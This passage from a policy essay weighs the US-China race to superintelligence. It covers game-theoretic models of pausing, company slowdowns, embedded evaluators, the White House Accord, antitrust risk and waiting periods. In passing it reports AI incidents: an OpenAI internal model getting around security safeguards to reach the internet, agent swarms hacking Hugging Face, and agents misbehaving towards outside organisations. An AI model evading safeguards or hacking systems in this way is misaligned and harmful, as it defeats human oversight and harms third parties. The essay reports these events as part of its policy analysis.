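3. The rival would use that advantage worse than the leader would.
4. Going faster makes the leader more likely to be first.
5. Therefore, the leader should go faster.

The third premise can hold even if no one is sure which values are right. Aschenbrenner prefers democracies because they can correct their mistakes, whereas a dictator with an obedient robot army and near-perfect lie detection might never lose power. Permanent rule of this kind is a serious worry about any government, and China's record makes it hard to dismiss. But a Chinese official who distrusted American power could use the same argument to justify speed in China, and if both countries accept it, both will race.

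The conclusion also needs the premise that the gain from being first outweighs any danger that speed adds. Aschenbrenner takes this into account and recommends a "healthy lead", partly so that the United States can slow down at critical moments.

### Is China racing to superintelligence?

In 2024, Aschenbrenner argued that China would make an extraordinary effort to compete if its leaders came to see what AGI would mean for national power. He said it could do so by stealing American algorithms and building more power stations, since it had added roughly as much electricity capacity in a decade as the whole United States had. Chhabra (2025), who leads Anthropic's national security policy, told US senators that the Chinese Communist Party was already "mobilizing vast national resources" to catch up with and surpass the United States.

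A country can try to catch up in AI without racing to superintelligence. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* describes a "fast follow" strategy, in which China spends about ten years catching up in chip production, accepts that its models may lag in the meantime, and concentrates on applying AI in areas such as manufacturing. However, Roussel and colleagues mention that Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, announced a roadmap to superintelligence with more than $53 billion in investment. The announcement shows that a large Chinese company has this goal, but not that China would reach it soon if American companies slowed down.

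Most estimates put Chinese models less than a year behind American ones. The security company Recorded Future (2025) put Chinese generative models about three to six months behind in May 2025. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* gives the same range. It explains that America's fivefold advantage in computing power hasn't produced a larger lead because both countries divide their chips among many companies. Chhabra put the American lead at six to nine months at an event recorded in Stanford FSI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, and the New Frontier of Artificial Intelligence in National Security*.

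Nobody can measure this gap exactly. Two models can score about the same on one test and far apart on another, and companies keep some of their best models private. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in how the US government treats its Chinese competitors.

Chhabra's explanation for the narrow gap weakens the first premise. Chinese developers use distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Chhabra thinks the American lead might be about 18 months without it. If so, distillation saves Chinese developers 9 to 12 months, and their progress depends partly on how quickly American companies release models to copy. If those companies slowed down, China would probably keep developing AI, but it would have less to copy and might take longer to build the same systems.

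### How much is first place worth?

Aschenbrenner's main historical example is the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army, but an American-led coalition with weapons 20 to 30 years more advanced defeated it in a 100-hour ground war. The coalition lost 31 tanks and Iraq lost more than 3,000. Aschenbrenner expects billions of automated scientists to make a century of military progress in less than a decade, so a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could matter as much as the coalition's lead of decades did. It might even let the leader find and destroy a rival's nuclear weapons.

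The comparison is reasonable if superintelligence speeds up making weapons as much as designing them. The coalition won with aircraft that it had spent years building and training people to use. Aschenbrenner answers that robots would build factories too, but existing factories would have to make the first robots, and China has a great many factories. ChinAI's newsletter article *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition* criticises the idea that first place is decisive and compares AI to electricity, which changed armed forces over decades.

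It is also unclear what a country would have to lead in. *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) points out that one country might have the best model while another has more AI in its factories, vehicles and hospitals. A lead matters militarily if it lets one side do something the other can't counter, such as disabling the other's weapons through a cyberattack. Even supporters of the race disagree about what counts as winning. *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China* (Leavy, 2026) argues that a country can win either by reaching superintelligence first or by supplying the freely downloadable models that everyone else builds on. China already leads in the second, with three billion downloads of its Qwen models in six months. If supplying those models is what counts, reaching superintelligence a few months sooner would do little to help a country win.

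The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949, but this did not stop the Soviet Union from building its own. Being first to superintelligence could stop rivals from catching up, particularly if the system quickly improved itself, but the leader would then have the least time to check what it had built.

A decisive advantage would also give the laggard a reason to act before it lost, so the more decisive the advantage, the more dangerous it is to be visibly close to winning. Bauschard cites a warning by FP Analytics that China might move against Taiwan or disrupt American AI projects if it believed that American companies were close to AGI. This is the same commitment problem that could lead people to attack a rising AI. Aschenbrenner also expects the incentives for a first strike to be "tremendous".

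### Would the winner control what it built?

It matters who builds superintelligence first only if the builder can control it. Suppose a country values winning safely at 10, a rival's safe victory at 0 and a loss of control at −20. At a careful pace, it has a 60% chance of being first, and there is a 10% chance that whoever is first loses control. Its expected payoff is 0.9 × 6 − 0.1 × 20 = 3.4. If speed raises its chance of being first to 80% and the chance of losing control to q, its payoff becomes:

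8(1 − q) − 20q = 8 − 28q

This is above 3.4 only while q is below about 16%. Raising the chance of winning by 20 percentage points would not justify seven points more risk. Someone who thought a Chinese victory nearly as bad as losing control would accept much more risk, so people who agree about the technology can still disagree about speed because they view the Chinese government differently.

Bauschard accuses Amodei of contradicting himself by warning that AI could escape human control while fearing that it would obediently serve China. The charge is unfair, because the passage that Bauschard quotes describes two different bad outcomes. Amodei says there that Chinese projects would risk misalignment and that, even if they avoided it, they could dominate democracies militarily. He concludes only that democracies can slow down by no more than the lead they hold, which is a much weaker claim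 than "go faster".

### When would a state pause out of self-interest?

Roussel and colleagues ask whether two states that care only about themselves would always race. In their model, each state chooses whether to race or to pause for maximum safety. The model assumes that superintelligence is safe if it comes from a state that paused, but has a 15% chance of causing a catastrophe for both states if it comes from one that raced. They draw the 15% figure from surveys of AI researchers. Whether the states race depends on four quantities.

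- The capability gap, Δ, measures how far ahead the leader is.
- The winner's advantage, W, runs from 0 to 1. A safe win is worth 1, and a rival's safe win is worth 1 − W.
- The cost of uncontrolled superintelligence, C, uses the same scale, so a C of 4 makes a catastrophe four times as bad as a safe win is good.
- Technological uncertainty, σ, measures how unsure the states are about what it would take to build superintelligence. When σ is high, a lead is less likely to decide who wins.

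If both states make the same choice, the leader wins with probability 1/(1 + e^(−Δ/σ)). If only one races, its odds of winning rise by a factor of e^B, where B = 0.15/σ.

In this example, two equal states have W = 1, C = 4 and σ = 0.1. If only one state races, its chance of winning rises from 50% to 82%. The first number in each cell is state A's expected payoff and the second is state B's.

| | B pauses | B races |
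|---|---|---|
| **A pauses** | 0.50, 0.50 | −0.31, 0.20 |
| **A races** | 0.20, −0.31 | −0.18, −0.18 |

If B pauses, A gets 0.50 by pausing and 0.20 by racing, so A pauses. If B races, A loses less by racing than by pausing. Mutual pausing and mutual racing are both equilibria. Roussel and colleagues call this a world of Trust.

In general, a state pauses when its rival pauses if:

C ≥ W(1 − e^(−B))q/0.15 − 1

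It pauses even when its rival races if:

C ≥ 0.85W(e^B − 1)q/0.15 − 1

Here q is the rival's chance of winning when both make the same choice. The two equal states have thresholds of about 1.6 and 8.9. Both race if C is below the lower threshold (Preemption), and both pause if it is above the upper one, whatever each expects the other to do (Safe Harmony). Halving the winner's advantage lowers the thresholds to about 0.3 and 3.9, while doubling the uncertainty instead lowers them to about 0.8 and 2.2. Either change would lead both states in the table to pause without needing to trust each other.

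A large lead can also help. If the leader has a 90% chance of winning at equal speeds and C is still 4, the leader pauses whatever the laggard does. The laggard pauses too, because racing would be worth 0.08 to it, compared with 0.10 for pausing. If C were 2, as in the earlier leader-and-laggard example, the laggard would race, a situation that Roussel and colleagues call Subversion.

The model shows that the argument from rivals doesn't hold for every self-interested state. It doesn't show that the United States and China are in a situation where a pause would last. Roussel and colleagues think the perceived harm from losing control is rising, citing expert warnings, opinion polls and the declaration 28 countries signed at the 2023 AI safety summit at Bletchley Park, England. Bessent's statements suggest that the perceived advantage of winning is very high too. American officials do recognise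 some shared danger, since by October 2026 they were planning to propose an emergency AI notification system with China (Brown 2026, *U.S. to propose emergency AI notification system with China*).

The assumption most favourable to pausing is that a pause removes all the danger. Suppose instead that pausing only reduced the risk from 15% to 10% but slowed a state just as much. In the example with C = 4, a state whose rival paused would then get a payoff of 0.13 from racing and 0.05 from pausing. Each state would race whatever the other did. The case for a pause therefore depends on researchers being able to make real progress on reducing the risk during it.

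### The missile gap

Two states that would each pause if they expected the other to pause can still end up in a race if one wrongly believes the other is racing. Something similar happened during the Cold War, after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, in 1957. Many Americans believed that the Soviet Union was also far ahead in long-range missiles, and Soviet leaders encouraged the mistake by boasting. In 1958, American intelligence officials forecast that the Soviet Union could have 500 intercontinental missiles by 1961 or 1962. John F. Kennedy campaigned for president on the "missile gap" in 1960.

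Satellite photographs soon showed that the missile gap favoured the United States. In September 1961, an American intelligence estimate put the number of Soviet launchers at 10 to 25, fewer than the United States had. The United States went on to deploy 1,000 Minuteman missiles anyway. The Soviet Union expanded its own force through the 1960s and had more intercontinental missiles than the United States by about 1970. The American buildup, encouraged by fear of a large Soviet force, was one reason among others for the Soviet expansion.

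The comparison with AI is imperfect. Most American officials believe that the United States is ahead of China in AI and fear losing the lead, whereas in 1960 many thought the country was already behind. The Soviet Union was in fact building missiles, just as Chinese companies are building advanced AI. But the missile gap shows that a government can be badly wrong about how far and how fast a rival is moving, and that correcting the error may not stop the programmes it helped to justify.

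Some people who promote the AI race have a financial interest in it. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes a full-page advertisement that Alexandr Wang, then chief executive of the AI company Scale AI, placed in The Washington Post just after Trump's inauguration in 2025, telling the new president that "America Must Win the AI War". Andreessen, who invests in AI companies, has called Chinese global domination the greatest risk of AI. Their financial interest is a good reason to ask for better evidence than their own claims, although they may still be right about China.

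### Can a lead pay for safety?

Aschenbrenner argues that a country with a large enough lead can avoid the danger of haste by "cashing in" part of that lead to make its systems safe. With a two-month lead, the United States would have no margin for safety and would almost certainly race. With a two-year lead, it could delay six months to make sure its systems were safe, then offer China a deal once China knew it could not win. This is the best argument for speed because it accepts that racing all the way to superintelligence would be reckless.

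A developer that reaches advanced capabilities early and then waits also has more informative systems to study than one that goes slowly throughout. Amodei says that a pause in 2023 would have made little sense because the models were too weak to deceive people or act coherently as agents, so researchers could have learned little from them about controlling stronger ones.

But the lead may be too short. In the first *We Must Pace the Frontier* essay, Amodei argues that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. Chhabra estimates the American lead at six to nine months, so on Anthropic's own figures it would cover at most three-quarters of one extra year. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) thinks that making the risk very small would take many years. Lifland would pause AI research and development as soon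 as possible and try to negotiate with China. If China seemed determined to race anyway, Lifland would have the United States resume, but go as slowly as it could without losing.

Going faster might not lengthen the lead either. If Chinese companies copy American models, a leader that speeds up also speeds up its rivals. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei acknowledges that being ahead "also accelerates the field", but thinks a leader can do more to spread safe practices. Mowshowitz replies in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026) that a company can spread good practices from second place, and that its pursuit of superintelligence encourages others to pursue it too.

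In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, Parrack (2026) argues that measuring the American lead in months understates how much the United States can slow down. Its main advantage is that it has about nine times as much AI computing power as China. A leading American company has perhaps 3.5 times as much as its Chinese counterpart, which might make its research about 1.9 times as fast when their models are equally capable. It could then match the Chinese company's pace with about 29% of its computing power and use the rest for safety, security or customers. Even if the two countries' models became equally good, the United States could run about nine times as many copies.

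Parrack also suggests that a company may lose little ground by moving more slowly. OpenAI lost weeks or months in 2026 to failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release, and it notified more than 100 organisations that its agents might have misbehaved towards them. A steadier company might have avoided some of this. It would also have had more time to protect its models from theft, which could quickly erase any lead.

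This argument is better than the one based on months, but it depends on whether each country pools its chips. A single project with all of China's computing power would have more than any one American company, unless the leading Chinese company already held at least 29% of the national total. American companies would then have to pool their own resources or give up some of the margin that Parrack wants them to use for safety. The advantage could also shrink if export controls failed.

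The safety argument for speed works only if developers actually use their lead to slow down and work on safety, and it is easy to promise to do so later. A company that always finds its lead slightly too small to slow down will behave exactly like one that never meant to. The promise would be more convincing if the company said in advance how large a lead it needed, what result would make it stop, and what its researchers would do with the time. Outsiders could then check whether it kept to the plan when a competitor released something impressive.

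Spending on safety is weaker evidence, because a company can increase its safety budget and still race. The share of computing power that goes to improving capability would be better evidence, as would a delay that lost the company customers and ended only after researchers had solved a named problem. Slower progress would also count if the company chose it, but not if the work had become harder, because then the company would have given nothing up.

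Anthropic's record does not yet settle the matter. Amodei says the company has often given up revenue or substantial parts of its commercial lead for its mission. But ABC News's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) contrasts his calls to slow down with METR's finding that Anthropic's progress had sped up. Most of that acceleration came before Amodei's September essay, so it does not show that the company broke its word. METR's check on Anthropic's computing power would have been better evidence, but it is unfinished.

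## Can AI companies slow down without a law?

A company that promises to use its lead for safety can do so without waiting for a government. In a 2023 open letter, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with extreme risks from technology, asked all AI companies to pause their training runs for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed the letter. Felstead (2026) writes in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that no company paused, because none could be confident that the others would follow.

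Amodei also saw little use for a pause in 2023 because he thought researchers could learn little about safety from the models of the time. He compares trying to make those models safer with studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria, but calls current models an almost endless gold mine of insight. A company that saw no use for the extra time would have carried on in 2023 even with a guarantee that its rivals would stop. By 2026 Amodei no longer had this reason to carry on, but companies still had the problem of trusting their rivals to stop.

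In June 2026, Anthropic said that it expected to slow down or temporarily pause if other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same. The employees' statement followed in July. Of its first 1,134 signatories, 533 worked at Anthropic, 330 at OpenAI, 191 at Google and 62 at Meta, and the total later reached 1,386. *Pacing the Frontier* lists Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI among the signatories. Mowshowitz reports in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that Anthropic also endorsed the statement as a company.

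The statement called for tools that would make it possible to slow down, but did not commit anyone to using them. John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, urged companies in an added comment to start designing such tools voluntarily, before the US government got involved. Ilya Sutskever, who signed later, wrote that the plan would work only if it was international, and that doing it badly could make things worse.

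The government was already holding back some models when the statement appeared. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic had suspended its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and that officials had made OpenAI delay the full release of GPT-5.6. Both measures limited who could use a finished model, but the signatories were worried about automated AI research, which a company can continue without releasing anything.

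### Amodei's three steps

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September 2026, Amodei cited both recursive self-improvement and the Hugging Face break-in as reasons to slow down. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm of agents could take over the entire internet with a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He proposed three steps, which companies and governments need not take strictly in order.

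1. Every frontier company accepts embedded evaluators. They check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine how it trains models as well as the finished models.
2. Frontier companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government support where the law stands in their way.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, while taking seriously the difficulty of verifying that everyone complies.

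Anthropic immediately committed to embedded evaluators, which it could do alone. Evaluators let outsiders check whether a company is keeping a promise about pace, but they do not slow the company down, and it still has to make the promise.

The heads of three rival companies replied the same day (Berkowitz, 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*). Musk, who had stayed out of earlier calls for a slowdown, wrote "Dario is right." Hassabis said the direction was right but the details needed working through. Altman agreed on the need to pace frontier development, and his reply was the most specific because he also said OpenAI would match the commitment on evaluators (Constantin, 2026, *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*). None of the three specified what pace would be too fast.

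David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, dared Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he wrote, people would know the essay was "just another bid for regulatory capture", meaning an attempt by companies to shape rules for their own benefit.

### What the companies paused

Altman had already said in July that the Hugging Face break-in had forced OpenAI to pause its own model training, Axios reports. In August, OpenAI announced a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release. It also kept its largest planned reinforcement-learning run on hold while it tested safeguards on a smaller scale. TechSpot attributes this to the break-in and to OpenAI's finding that its new Astra model had "critical" cybersecurity capabilities. Anthropic had paused some of its own training by early September, after a series of hacks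 by AI agents, according to *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026).

OpenAI stopped again when an internal model got around security safeguards and gained unauthorised access to the internet, according to Lotz (2026, *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*). OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) says this pause covered training and evaluation of the company's most capable models and lasted from 20 September to 1 October. OpenAI now trains frontier models with no live internet access, and a central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

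These pauses show that a company will stop valuable work without a law or a promise from its rivals when it has just seen its own systems fail. That fits the theory of mutual restraint, in which a firm slows down on its own if it considers the danger high enough. But OpenAI resumed within two weeks of the September failure, and its pause did not require Google or Anthropic to wait.

Anthropic's decision in November was different because no incident prompted it. Amodei announced on 30 November that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. Pretraining is the long first stage of training, in which a model learns from a very large amount of data. Smaller research projects continued. Anthropic also stopped releasing new frontier models to the general public until it had better filters against misuse.

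The six-week delay may do little to postpone dangerous capabilities. Lifland reports that forecasters at the AI Futures Project modelled it and estimated a median postponement of two to three days. To illustrate how the effect could be so small, suppose the new model would have made Anthropic's research 6% faster. Researchers who use the old model for another 42 days then lose only about two and a half days of progress, because the rest of their work continues as before.

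At that rate, Anthropic would need more than 120 such delays to gain one year, and Amodei hopes for one or two. The company's new waiting period, which keeps each frontier model out of capability research for 14 days, might do more because it applies to every such model. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) reports that a 14-day wait delays superintelligence by 37 days in the AI Futures Project's latest model of AI progress.

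Häggström had compared the industry to a driver doing 90 km/h in thick fog near the edge of the Grand Canyon, and had taken Amodei's September plan as an offer to slow to 50. After the November essay, Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, raised the 50 to 85, and thinks the driver should stop the car.

The criticism is fair if the delay was meant to gain time. But the estimate of two to three days leaves out what Anthropic does with the six weeks. If its engineers make the next model much harder to steal, the delay could be worth far more than three days of slower progress. Anthropic could make that case by publishing what it fixed before training began.

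### The race to the top

Amodei also hopes that other companies will copy Anthropic's restraint. In a race to the top, a company adopts a safer practice that attracts staff or customers, and rivals adopt it to avoid losing them. When a candidate accepts a job because of a responsible practice, Amodei asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. Amodei says that after a few candidates have done so, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. Customers and the press sometimes have a similar effect, and rivals can also use safety techniques that Anthropic publishes.

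The mechanism is plausible because skilled AI researchers are scarce and several companies want the same people. On the day the essay was published, Altman promised to match the commitment on evaluators, which looks like an example. But a practice is harder to copy if it slows a company down, as did the training pledge that Anthropic dropped in February 2026. Employees who own shares in their company may also care less about a safety practice when it threatens the company's lead.

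Even if rivals copied all of Anthropic's practices, they might still build something they could not control. Mowshowitz considers those practices "woefully inadequate" and objects that the company's lead also speeds up the race to superintelligence.

Mowshowitz also notices a weakness in the hiring argument. Someone who wants to work at Anthropic has to fit in there, so they may praise a safety practice whether or not it influenced them. Rivals would then overestimate how much the practice helps recruitment. Mowshowitz thinks the effects are usually good anyway, but a rival that discovered the mistake could drop the practice without losing many candidates.

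The commercial sacrifices that Amodei cites in support of the strategy show that Anthropic sometimes puts safety first, but not that the industry is safer than it would have been without Anthropic. That also depends on how much the company's success made OpenAI and Google speed up.

### Can evaluators hold a company to its word?

Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators, so people can start to judge this part of the plan by its results. Amodei compares them to the supervisors that regulators place inside some banks. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, replies that banks accept supervisors because the government requires it and can impose heavy fines. Karpf expects that without that threat, evaluators will resemble Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved Enron's books before the energy company collapsed.

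Karpf sees money as the main difficulty. Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year. An evaluator who sits beside its engineers and does similar work for a fifth of the pay will eventually apply for a job there, and may be reluctant to offend a future employer. If evaluators earned as much as the engineers, the money would probably come from funders who had also invested in Anthropic. Karpf also quotes the writer SE Gyges, who argues that METR is too small and too close to Anthropic to be a real check, and that Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has.

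METR's record is better than the comparison with Arthur Andersen suggests. METR found that Anthropic's progress had sped up, which was awkward for a company calling for a slowdown, and said that Anthropic's August risk report had understated the acceleration. An evaluator that had lost its independence would probably have kept quiet about both.

Gyges is right about authority, though. Any promise about pace would depend on checks like the one on computing power that Anthropic dropped midway. METR could tell the public what had happened but could not make Anthropic continue. By contrast, a bank that stopped a supervisor's inspection halfway through would be in serious trouble with its regulator.

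A company that voluntarily gives an evaluator access can reassure rivals that it is not hiding a lead, even if the evaluator cannot punish it. This works less well if the company has decided to break its word, because it can end the access first. Rivals would still notice that the access had ended, provided the company had announced in advance how long it would last.

### The White House Accord

The US government responded to the September calls for a slowdown mainly with another voluntary promise. On 29 September 2026, Trump and six technology executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which is now Trump's preferred term for artificial intelligence. The executives were Sundar Pichai of Google, Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia, according to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants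 Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*.

The Accord asks every company that trains and deploys frontier models to set up four layers of control. Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) quotes the Accord's wording for each layer.

| Layer | Who is responsible | What they do |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | The company | Monitor models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and make sure they do not hack other systems |
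| Internal checks | A team inside the company | Confirm that the controls work as intended and that someone fixes any problems |
| External checks | An independent auditor or evaluator | Assess separately whether the controls work as intended |
| Board oversight | A committee of independent directors | Receive reports from everyone above and ensure that someone fixes any problems |

These layers might have helped OpenAI earlier in the year, when two employees' warnings about weak monitoring went no further than its executives. Under the Accord, an internal team that found the same weakness would report to independent directors, who have less reason to care about a release date.

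But the Accord does not limit how fast anyone develops AI. A company could set up all four layers and still race. It could also pass the audit with weak controls, since the auditor checks only whether they work "as intended". The Accord creates no new regulatory requirements, and the signatories say only that it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law. Trump called the Accord morally binding and told reporters that AI companies should police themselves.

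The signatories disagreed about what they had achieved. Amodei told reporters that the Accord was only "a start", while Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). Sacks's reading would make further rules unnecessary. But OpenAI's history is a reason to doubt that self-policing is enough, because the company had also chosen the safety procedures it used before the break-in.

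### Why an agreement to slow down may be illegal

The signatories of the Accord also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards. If they used those meetings to agree on how fast to develop AI, they might break US antitrust (competition) law. Section 1 of the Sherman Act bans agreements "in restraint of trade". Courts judge most agreements between competitors by the rule of reason, weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. But they condemn some agreements per se, without considering any justification.

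An agreement between competitors to limit output is a standard example of a per se antitrust violation. Felstead points out that a coordinated pause has the same form, because competitors would be agreeing not to develop or release products. A court might never consider their intention to prevent a catastrophe.

It might not help even under the rule of reason. An association of engineers once banned its members from competing on price and argued that cheap engineering would endanger the public. The Supreme Court rejected that defence in *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States*, because the Sherman Act is based on the assumption that competition produces better results. AI companies could reply that a catastrophe would harm billions of people who never bought their products. Felstead thinks a court might be more sympathetic to that argument, but a company would have to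 risk years of litigation to find out, and would have to pay three times the plaintiffs' losses if it failed.

The legal risk depends on how companies arrange the pause. In *Coordinated Pausing*, Alaga and Schuett (2023) propose that developers test their models for dangerous capabilities. If a model failed, its developer would stop work on it, other developers would stop work on similar models, and everyone would resume once the danger was under control. The table lists the scheme's four versions with Felstead's assessment of each.

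| Version | Who decides on a pause | Antitrust risk |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary | Each developer, under public pressure | Low, because the developers have no agreement |
| Collective | All the developers, on conditions they have agreed | High, because a court could treat it as a limit on output |
| Shared auditor | An auditor with a separate contract with each developer | Easier to defend, but one company's failed test still stops another's work |
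| Legal | The law | Mostly disappears, because the companies are obeying a statute |

Clear commitments, notification, verification and penalties for cheating would make a pause last, but a plaintiff would also use them to prove that an illegal agreement existed. The pause with the least legal risk is therefore the one that companies have the most reason to abandon when a rival does not follow.

Four consumers have already filed a class action, *Buist v. Anthropic*, claiming that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI illegally agreed to slow the improvement of competing products. The complaint, which uses no secret documents, treats Amodei's essay as an offer and the other executives' replies as acceptance, according to *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026). Amodei had written that some safety conversations would need a narrow antitrust waiver, which the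 plaintiffs present as proof that the companies knew the risk. Altman said two days later that OpenAI would not wait for a waiver, which they present as proof of intent.

The complaint does not claim that the companies' safety concerns are fake. The plaintiffs have to show that the companies reached an agreement, which is harder than showing that they approved of the same essay. None of the executives' replies named a speed or a date, and Google released four Gemini 4 models in the following ten weeks. With so little sign of a slowdown, it would be difficult to argue that subscribers lost much from one. Even so, the case gives every company's lawyers a reason to discourage further public promises.

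Some critics think the companies exaggerate the obstacle. In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request for an antitrust exemption "a ruse" and argue that companies can hold properly structured safety talks without one. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) records a debate in November about whether existing law allows genuine safety cooperation or officials need to clarify it. Felstead does not want a general exemption either, because it could become cover for ordinary collusion, and suggests that the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission explain when they would judge a safety pause by the rule of reason.

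Much of this disagreement comes from treating all cooperation alike. Companies that share a method for testing whether a model can build weapons have a good legal defence, because sharing it does not reduce anyone's output. Companies that agree not to train a larger model before June face much more legal risk. OpenAI's promise to develop standards with other companies "with or without government support" is fairly safe as long as the standards concern testing. Amodei's proposed limits on the rate of progress would be riskier, which is why he asks for government help in the essay.

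Companies could also slow down without agreeing to anything. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms can keep to a safe pace by watching and responding to each other. A company that decides for itself does not break the Sherman Act. Each company could publish its own limits and let evaluators confirm that it was keeping to them. But if *Buist* succeeds, even this could become risky, because a court would have treated public statements and replies as an agreement.

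### Would a slowdown protect the leaders?

A limit on competition can improve safety and also benefit the companies that are winning. Karpf believes Amodei's fears are sincere but says each of the proposals benefits Anthropic. Anthropic already does much of the testing it wants the government to require of others, so a new rule would cost its competitors more. Karpf also argued in September that Amodei was "not worried enough to delay going public". Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November, eleven days before it announced the delay in pretraining. Altman, by contrast, postponed OpenAI's share sale and said the company could do its safety work better as a private company.

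Sacks made a similar accusation for the opposite reason. Karpf wants the government to regulate AI companies more firmly and thinks the companies should not write the rules, whereas Sacks suspects they want rules only to keep competitors out. Both describe a real incentive, but a proposal is not wrong just because it benefits Anthropic. Strict inspections would benefit an airline with good mechanics and also protect passengers.

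Anthropic has since met part of Sacks's challenge by delaying its own model before any law required it to. It also opposes two things one would expect a company seeking protection to want. Amodei says a federal law should leave states free to pass stricter ones, and complying with it should not shield AI companies from lawsuits. Mowshowitz, who criticises much of the November essay, strongly agrees on both points. These positions are better evidence of sincerity than the delay, which has done Anthropic little harm if the estimate of two to three days is right.

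Karpf would prefer that the Federal Trade Commission enforce existing law more aggressively and hold companies liable for the harm their products cause. This could start immediately, and the industry would not be designing its own oversight. But liability works mainly after the harm, and a company can't pay more than it has, so it has no financial reason to care how much worse a disaster gets once the damages are enough to bankrupt it.

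The design of a limit is a better guide to whom it protects than its supporters' motives are. If every company had to improve its models at the same rate, whoever was ahead would stay ahead. A limit on the level of capability would bind the leader first and let others close the gap, so Anthropic would have more to lose from it than from a limit on the rate of improvement.

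## What laws could slow a race?

Anthropic's waiting period lasts 14 days, although Amodei recommends 60 to 90. BNN Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) describes the shorter period as a sign of pressure from investors and the race. Constantin's *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (2026) reports that Amodei calls even a six-week delay "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A law could ease that pressure by making every company in the country wait equally long.

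Amodei proposes five principles for a federal law.

1. Companies assess the risks each time they start training a new frontier model or using it internally, and they disclose serious incidents.
2. Government agencies, or organisations they license, test the models.
3. Every frontier company accepts embedded evaluators.
4. A waiting period stops a new model from immediately helping to build its successors.
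5. Governments pace the frontier, for example by blocking a model that passes a capability threshold before safety and security have improved to match.

Assessments, tests and evaluators mainly give outsiders information, while waiting periods and thresholds limit how fast development can proceed. A law can also change how much a company gains from moving fast, usually by making it pay for the harm it causes.

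| Measure | What it changes | Who must do what | What triggers it | How a company could evade it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting period | Rate | A company keeps a new model out of capability research for a set time | A significantly more capable model | Describe capability research as something else |
| Compute cap | Rate | A company limits the computing power it spends on capability research | Use above the cap | Get more from the same chips |
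| Licence | Rate | A company shows that a model is safe enough before continuing | A capability threshold | Train the model to do well on the required tests |
| Reports and audits | Information | A company assesses risks and reports incidents, and auditors check its work | A large new model, an incident or a fixed date | Keep risky work outside the legal definitions |
| Liability | Payoff | A careless company compensates the people it harms | Harm followed by a lawsuit | Own too little to pay |

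### How much time does a waiting period buy?

The waiting period is meant to prevent recursive self-improvement without human intervention or understanding. For the first 60 to 90 days, a company could not use a significantly more capable model to improve future frontier models. A regulator could later lengthen the wait substantially. Amodei does not object to companies using AI models to filter data and speed up calculations on their chips, which they have done for years.

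Suppose a company takes 180 days to build each model, with help from the one before. If research stopped completely during the wait, a 14-day wait would lengthen the cycle to 194 days and a 90-day wait would lengthen it to 270. But the company can continue with its previous model. If the new model makes research m times as fast as the previous one, a wait of w days adds:

w × (1 − 1/m)

| Wait | Research stops | New model doubles research speed | New model raises research speed by 25% |
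|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 194 days | 187 days | 183 days |
| 90 days | 270 days | 225 days | 198 days |

With the 90-day wait and the 25% improvement, a company that finishes a model on day 0 uses the previous one until day 90. In that time it does work that would have taken 72 days with the new model. The remaining work takes 108 days with the new model, so the next model arrives on day 198.

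The same wait slows research more when models arrive faster. If each cycle took 30 days, a company under a 90-day rule would mostly have to use a model two generations behind its latest. With a 25% improvement per generation, research would run at 64% of full speed, and the cycle would lengthen to about 46 days. The wait adds more than 50% to a one-month cycle, compared with 10% for a six-month cycle. This supports Amodei's comparison of the waiting period to a control rod, which slows the reaction in a nuclear reactor.

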